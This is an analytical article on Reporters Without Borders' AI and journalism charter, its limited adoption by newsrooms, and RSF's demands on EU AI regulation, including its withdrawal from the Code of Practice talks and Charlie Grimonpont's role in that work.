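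WAN-IFRA instead reaffirmed its support for the Global Principles for Artificial Intelligence, which publishers' organisations had agreed among themselves. The principles are mainly requests for the companies that build and run AI systems to respect copyright, be transparent and pay for content, so a publisher can support them without changing much in its own newsroom.

The European Broadcasting Union was a partner in August but is also missing from the final list, and GIJN gives no reason. The European Federation of Journalists and the Thomson Foundation joined, which kept the number of partners at 16. People from WAN-IFRA and the broadcasting union are still among the 32 commission members, so a person's membership doesn't mean that their organisation endorsed the charter.

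RSF does not seem to have answered WAN-IFRA publicly. The January 2024 op-ed mentions "consensus and differences" but not the refusal, and independent evaluation is not among the four principles it discusses. The closest it comes to a reply is citing drug safety controls as a case where ethics rightly restrained technology. But drug regulators have laws, budgets and staff, and the charter created no equivalent. Grimonpont was not among the op-ed's six signatories, who were Ressa, Russell, Marcus, Charlie Beckett, Anya Schiffrin and Christophe Deloire, then RSF's secretary-general.

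### Who uses the charter?

The clearest case of adoption, though a small one, is Les Surligneurs, a French outlet run by journalists and researchers. It adopted most of the charter's text as its own rules in its *Charte sur les usages de l’IA* (2025), added a commitment to follow its environmental guidelines and gave itself six months to comply. It also kept the independent evaluation that WAN-IFRA had rejected, but did not say who would carry it out.

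RSF has also used the charter in its own work, referring to it in a report on Spinoza, an AI research assistant for journalists who cover climate change (RSF, 2025). IPTC, a standards body, welcomed the charter as a good match for its existing standards, but this endorsement doesn't show that newsrooms changed anything. Swiss publishers and broadcasters wrote their own national code, based on the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to Digital Watch's *Swiss media groups launch responsible AI journalism framework*.

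Many newsrooms have similar rules. All the news outlets in *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025) required labels on AI-generated content and human oversight for most or all uses of AI. But media groups were publishing AI guidelines before RSF's commission first met, so the similarity is poor evidence of the charter's influence. That influence is hard to judge even at AFP, whose global news director sat on the commission. AFP's 2026 policy fits the second and fourth principles well, but Fries described it to Chen without mentioning the charter.

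The charter could contribute most through independent evaluation. Research reviewed in CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* found that newsroom policies were poorly equipped to deal with subtle biases in tools from outside suppliers. A newsroom can catch a wrong date by reading the text, but it would need to test many outputs to notice that a tool consistently describes one group less favourably than another.

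No published study appears to have measured the charter's effect. *On Controlled Change* (2025), based on interviews in Dutch newsrooms, found that journalists saw their AI guidelines as guardrails that encouraged them to try new tools while staying alert to the ethical risks. But the guidelines were the newsrooms' own, not the charter, and interviews can't show whether such rules reduce errors. A researcher could count undisclosed uses of AI and uncorrected mistakes before and after adoption, and compare outlets that adopted the charter with similar ones that didn't, but this would be hard with so few documented adopters.

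## What has RSF asked of AI regulation, and how much of it can be attributed to him?

Grimonpont became RSF's head of AI and global issues between December 2023 and April 2024. The Reuters Institute's listing for a seminar on 6 December still described him as a project manager. By the International Journalism Festival the following April, according to GIJN, he was "head of the AI and global challenges desk", which is almost certainly the same job in a different translation. He held it in June 2025, but it is unclear whether he still does in late 2026.

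RSF's "journalism and technology desk" also works on AI. A February 2025 RSF report lists Vincent Berthier as the desk's head. Berthier (2025) posted on Bluesky about Russian propaganda in ChatGPT's search answers, Australia's failed attempt to regulate platforms and the errors in Apple's AI news summaries. Judging by the titles, Grimonpont's desk deals with AI alongside other worldwide problems, while Berthier's deals with platforms and digital tools. But the overlap is large, and an unsigned RSF statement on AI could have come from either desk.

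Many of RSF's statements on AI policy are unsigned or carry other people's names. RSF's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, spoke for the organization on the 2025 Paris AI summit and the EU's rules. Grimonpont's remarks come mainly from talks and interviews. At the April festival, for example, he warned about synthetic images and quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that people who are always lied to end up believing nothing.

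### Seven demands to a new Parliament

RSF published its main proposals on AI law on 12 June 2024, days after the European elections. It addressed them to the new Parliament and called the right to information the blind spot of AI regulation, as Stieffatre (2024) reported in *Reporters Without Borders believes that EU regulation on AI must take protection*. The EU had just finished negotiating the AI Act, so RSF was asking for changes to a law that had not yet come into force.

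RSF's *AI and the Right to Information* names no author. Its seven recommendations are, in short:

1. Make AI systems that give people access to news amplify varied and reliable sources.
2. Hold people and companies accountable for harmful deepfakes.
3. Give journalists and media outlets the right to know when AI companies use their work, to refuse, and to receive fair payment.
4. Fund AI safety and independent evaluation.
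5. Make news a priority for public investment in AI.
6. End the AI arms race and cooperate internationally.
7. Give regulators resources that match the industry's power.

Some of this is what any press organisation would ask for. About half of news publishers had blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, while a few large ones, such as Axel Springer and Le Monde, had signed deals with OpenAI. RSF feared that smaller outlets would get neither the money nor the readers. It proposed collective negotiations, possibly backed by a tax on AI companies' revenue, with an independent body sharing out the proceeds.

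The demands about safety, the arms race and the pace of development are more surprising, because they concern AI in general, not just the news.

### News as a high-risk use of AI

The AI Act puts the heaviest duties on uses of AI it lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, public services and employment. Companies have to evaluate and test these systems and reduce the risks they find. News is not on the list, and RSF wanted to add systems with a structural role in spreading news, meaning the largest social networks and search engines, and chatbots that answer questions about current events.

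By RSF's own account, companies evaluate their high-risk systems themselves, which limits what high-risk status alone would achieve. RSF therefore also asked that these systems be required to make reliable sources more visible, preserve journalistic values such as accuracy and impartiality when reusing news, and pass an independent evaluation. The European Commission's AI Office would write the standards with the media industry.

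An obvious objection to RSF's proposals for social networks and search engines is that the EU's Digital Services Act already covers these services. It requires the largest ones to disclose their ranking criteria, assess the risks they pose to society, submit to outside audits and offer a feed that does not use a profile of the user. RSF replies that very few people choose the alternative feed, particularly when the option is buried in the settings. This is a fair criticism of the feed requirement, but it does not apply to the audits.

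The case is stronger for chatbots, since a reader who gets one answer cannot see what the software left out. RSF cites a test around the 2023 Swiss and German elections, in which Microsoft's Copilot made mistakes in 30 per cent of its answers to factual questions and often wrongly attributed them to news outlets. A 2023 test is weak evidence of how often today's chatbots are wrong, but a false attribution damages an outlet's name just as much whatever the error rate.

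Other evidence in the document is weaker. RSF reports that in 2016 YouTube's algorithm was six times more likely to recommend videos favouring Donald Trump than videos favouring Hillary Clinton, and adds that this presumably played a significant role in the election result. The figure doesn't support that claim, because nobody can infer votes from a count of recommendations, and later experiments on feeds found small effects on opinion or none.

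RSF also has a stake in the remedies it proposes. It suggests identifying reliable sources through standards like its own Journalism Trust Initiative. It also asks the EU to fund a language model built on European media data and gives its own project, Spinoza, as the example. This doesn't make either a bad choice, but a legislator would want someone other than RSF to check whether the Journalism Trust Initiative works and whether a small outlet could afford to join it.

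### A share of the money for safety

RSF's fourth recommendation would require AI developers to spend on safety in proportion to what they spend on making their systems more capable. According to RSF, they spend about a thousand times as much on capability as on safety, and only about 2 per cent of scientific publications on AI deal with safety. About 70 per cent of people with a doctorate in AI now go into industry, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier, so the companies also employ many of the people who could check their work.

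RSF doesn't specify the proportion, which would determine how much a developer has to spend on safety. At a thousand to one, a developer that spends 10 billion dollars on capabilities spends 10 million on safety. If the law required one dollar for every ten, the same developer would have to spend 1 billion.

A company could also meet such a rule by relabeling existing spending as safety work. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and easier to sell, so the cost could be counted as either safety or product development. The rule would need a definition of safety work and an outside auditor, and RSF proposes neither. Still, a mandatory minimum has a clear advantage over voluntary spending, because every competitor would have to pay it.

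The same recommendation also calls for "strong, provably safe requirements" before a model's release, which would be much harder to meet. If RSF meant mathematical proof, this would keep every large language model off the market, because nobody has proved one safe. RSF probably meant something looser, such as convincing evidence from tests, but a law would have to specify which standard applies.

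### The arms race

RSF argues that governments copy the behaviour of companies. Just as a company releases its product too early when it fears losing to a rival, a government regulates its own companies less strictly when it fears losing to another country. Opponents of regulation in Europe warn that the EU will fall behind the United States, or that the West will fall behind China. RSF thinks such warnings can come true because people act on them, even if they were false at first.

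RSF's best argument is that a government that relaxes its AI rules to get ahead may harm its own public first, since unregulated social media did serious harm in the countries that developed it. RSF goes further on weapons. It accepts that AI may bring a short-term advantage, but calls an arms race a losing strategy for everyone and links it to existential threats to human societies.

RSF asks the EU to strengthen the Partnership on Information and Democracy (an agreement among governments), work for global standards on AI in the information space, and give journalists a role in international governance. It proposes no limit on military AI and no way for one country to check what another is building. These modest steps might improve the rules for news, but they seem unlikely to end an arms race.

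RSF wants democratic principles to be the basis of international AI governance, which makes China a particular difficulty. RSF cites a joint declaration on AI that France and China signed in May 2024 as a sign that cooperation is possible, but by its own count, China was detaining 123 journalists and press-freedom defenders in November 2024. France and China might well agree on the safety of AI weapons, but a shared standard for reliable news seems far less likely.

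### Pace, and a tenth of the budget

In the last recommendation, RSF asks the EU to control how fast companies develop and deploy AI. It says the speed should depend on people's ability to control the systems and to put safety measures and rules in place. It also asks that 10 per cent of AI companies' annual budgets go to international governance and oversight.

RSF wanted the AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, to consult mainly civil society and public research institutions rather than companies. It says that 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with company representatives. The Office had about 140 employees in April 2025, according to De La Feld (2025) in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*.

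Ten per cent is still a very high rate. The EU already charges the largest platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act, but it caps the fee at 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide net income. RSF's rate is 200 times as high, and it would apply to the whole budget rather than to profit. Using the budget makes some sense, since an AI company can spend billions while making a loss and would otherwise pay nothing. But RSF doesn't explain how it arrived at 10 per cent, who would collect the money or which international body would spend it. The Parliament also couldn't impose such a levy alone, because EU taxes need the agreement of every member state.

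RSF's demand for a limit on the pace of AI development is similarly incomplete. RSF mentions the open letter of March 2023 in which more than a thousand people called for a pause, but it doesn't ask for a pause of any particular length. Nor does it say what test a developer would have to fail before having to slow down, or who would decide. The EU could keep a model off its own market until regulators were satisfied, but it couldn't stop a company in California or Beijing from training one. The demand therefore depends on international cooperation, which RSF describes only in outline.

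RSF also appeals to public opinion, citing a 2023 poll in which 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. RSF's January 2024 op-ed in the Taipei Times made a similar claim about "an overwhelming majority of citizens" without naming a country. The American margin is wide enough to take seriously, but the poll doesn't show what Europeans think, and people may answer differently when they learn what they would give up if AI slowed down.

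### How close are these to Grimonpont's own views?

RSF's first recommendation is the closest to Grimonpont's own proposals. He told Ara that the law should force platforms to amplify good content, and suggested judging newsrooms by their methods. RSF asks for the same thing and proposes a standard for doing it. Its call for public-interest digital platforms also resembles his idea of a public social network.

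This similarity does not prove that Grimonpont wrote the recommendations. The interview took place a year after RSF published them, when he had worked on AI there for about two years. He may have brought the idea with him, as his 2022 book suggests, or he may have been explaining his employer's policy. RSF's passage on deepfakes also warns that convincing fakes lead people to doubt genuine material. The Arendt quotation he had used two months earlier makes the same point, but many people were making it in 2024.

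Grimonpont seems to have made no comparable statement under his own name about safety funding, the arms race or the 10 per cent levy. The nearest text on pace is the op-ed, which he didn't sign. He already headed the AI desk in June 2024, so he probably worked on the recommendations, and it would be odd if he had seriously disagreed with them. But it would be wrong to quote the levy as his proposal on that evidence.

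### RSF walks out of the Code of Practice

RSF next tried to influence how the EU would apply the Act. The Act sets out in broad terms the duties of companies that make general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice details how they can comply. The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code, with an advisory forum of companies, academics and civil-society groups, including RSF.

The third draft came out on 11 March 2025 and drew protests. In *Not fit for purpose* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists said it had joined translators' and writers' organisations in a letter attacking the code as "industry-friendly". On 25 March, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission. They objected that the draft made it "entirely voluntary" for the makers of the most powerful models to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy,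 which they said they had never intended. Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the member states, also signed the letter.

RSF left the negotiations on 2 April, citing the lack of guarantees for the right to information and the industry's excessive influence on the process. It also complained that the drafters had disregarded deepfakes and mass disinformation, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. Bruttin told the press that the code did not contain "a single concrete provision" against the proven dangers of AI to reliable information. Berthier wrote that RSF would not be the "useful idiots" of AI self-regulation.

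Both men spoke for RSF on the withdrawal. There is no good evidence that Grimonpont took part in the talks or in the decision to leave them.

The complaint about content was well founded, since the people who negotiated the law read the draft in much the same way. The complaint about influence is harder to judge from outside. A text can favour companies because they lobbied for it, or because the drafters thought no one would sign a stricter one. The code was also partly the wrong place for RSF's demands, because it applies to companies that make models, while RSF's main demand concerned services that rank and summarise news. Only a change to the Act itself could make those services high-risk.

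The Commission missed its 2 May deadline amid criticism and, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'*, an intense lobbying campaign by the digital giants. It published the final code on 10 July. The safety chapter requires makers of the most advanced models to always assess four risks: weapons such as biological ones, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation, which includes using a model to distort the beliefs of large populations. When they look for other risks, companies must also consider threats to freedom of information and democratic processes, but they largely decide for themselves which ones are serious enough to need further work. The code does not require chatbots to favour reliable news sources.

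WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works with video, wanted the code to protect the information environment and make AI content easier to detect. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the final version more balanced than the earlier drafts but still raises concerns. Companies can decline to sign, and models already on the market got two more years to comply with the Act. RSF's departure may have added to the pressure for a better text, but so many others were protesting that nobody can isolate its effect.

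### What has become of the demands

RSF had already changed its list before it left the talks. After the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, it issued seven new recommendations, which the Press Council of South Africa republished as *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*. The earlier demands on safety funding, the arms race, the pace of development and the 10 per cent are missing. RSF may still hold those views, since a short reaction to one summit isn't a complete programme. The seven recommendations are mostly about journalism: liability for developers, consent and payment for publishers, reliable sources in AI answers, and criminal penalties for harmful deepfakes.

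The new list is easier to apply. In 2024 RSF wanted independent evaluations of whole classes of systems. Now it argued that a product such as Apple Intelligence should not be on the market for reproducing news unless it could do so faithfully, link to the source and let people report errors. RSF had some reason for confidence, because Apple had suspended its news summaries in January 2025, a month after RSF called for their withdrawal, although others had complained too.

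EU law has mostly moved the other way. The Commission dropped its planned directive on AI liability, a decision RSF called deeply regrettable. An amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So even if the EU had put news on the high-risk list in 2024, as RSF asked, companies would probably not have to meet those duties yet.

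The same amendment partly met the demand on deepfakes. It banned AI apps that turn pictures of people into fake nudes, from 2 December 2026. RSF had asked for AI companies to prevent all harmful deepfakes made without a person's consent. The ban does not cover one of RSF's examples, thousands of false advertisements on Meta's platforms with deepfake videos of well-known Danish journalists.
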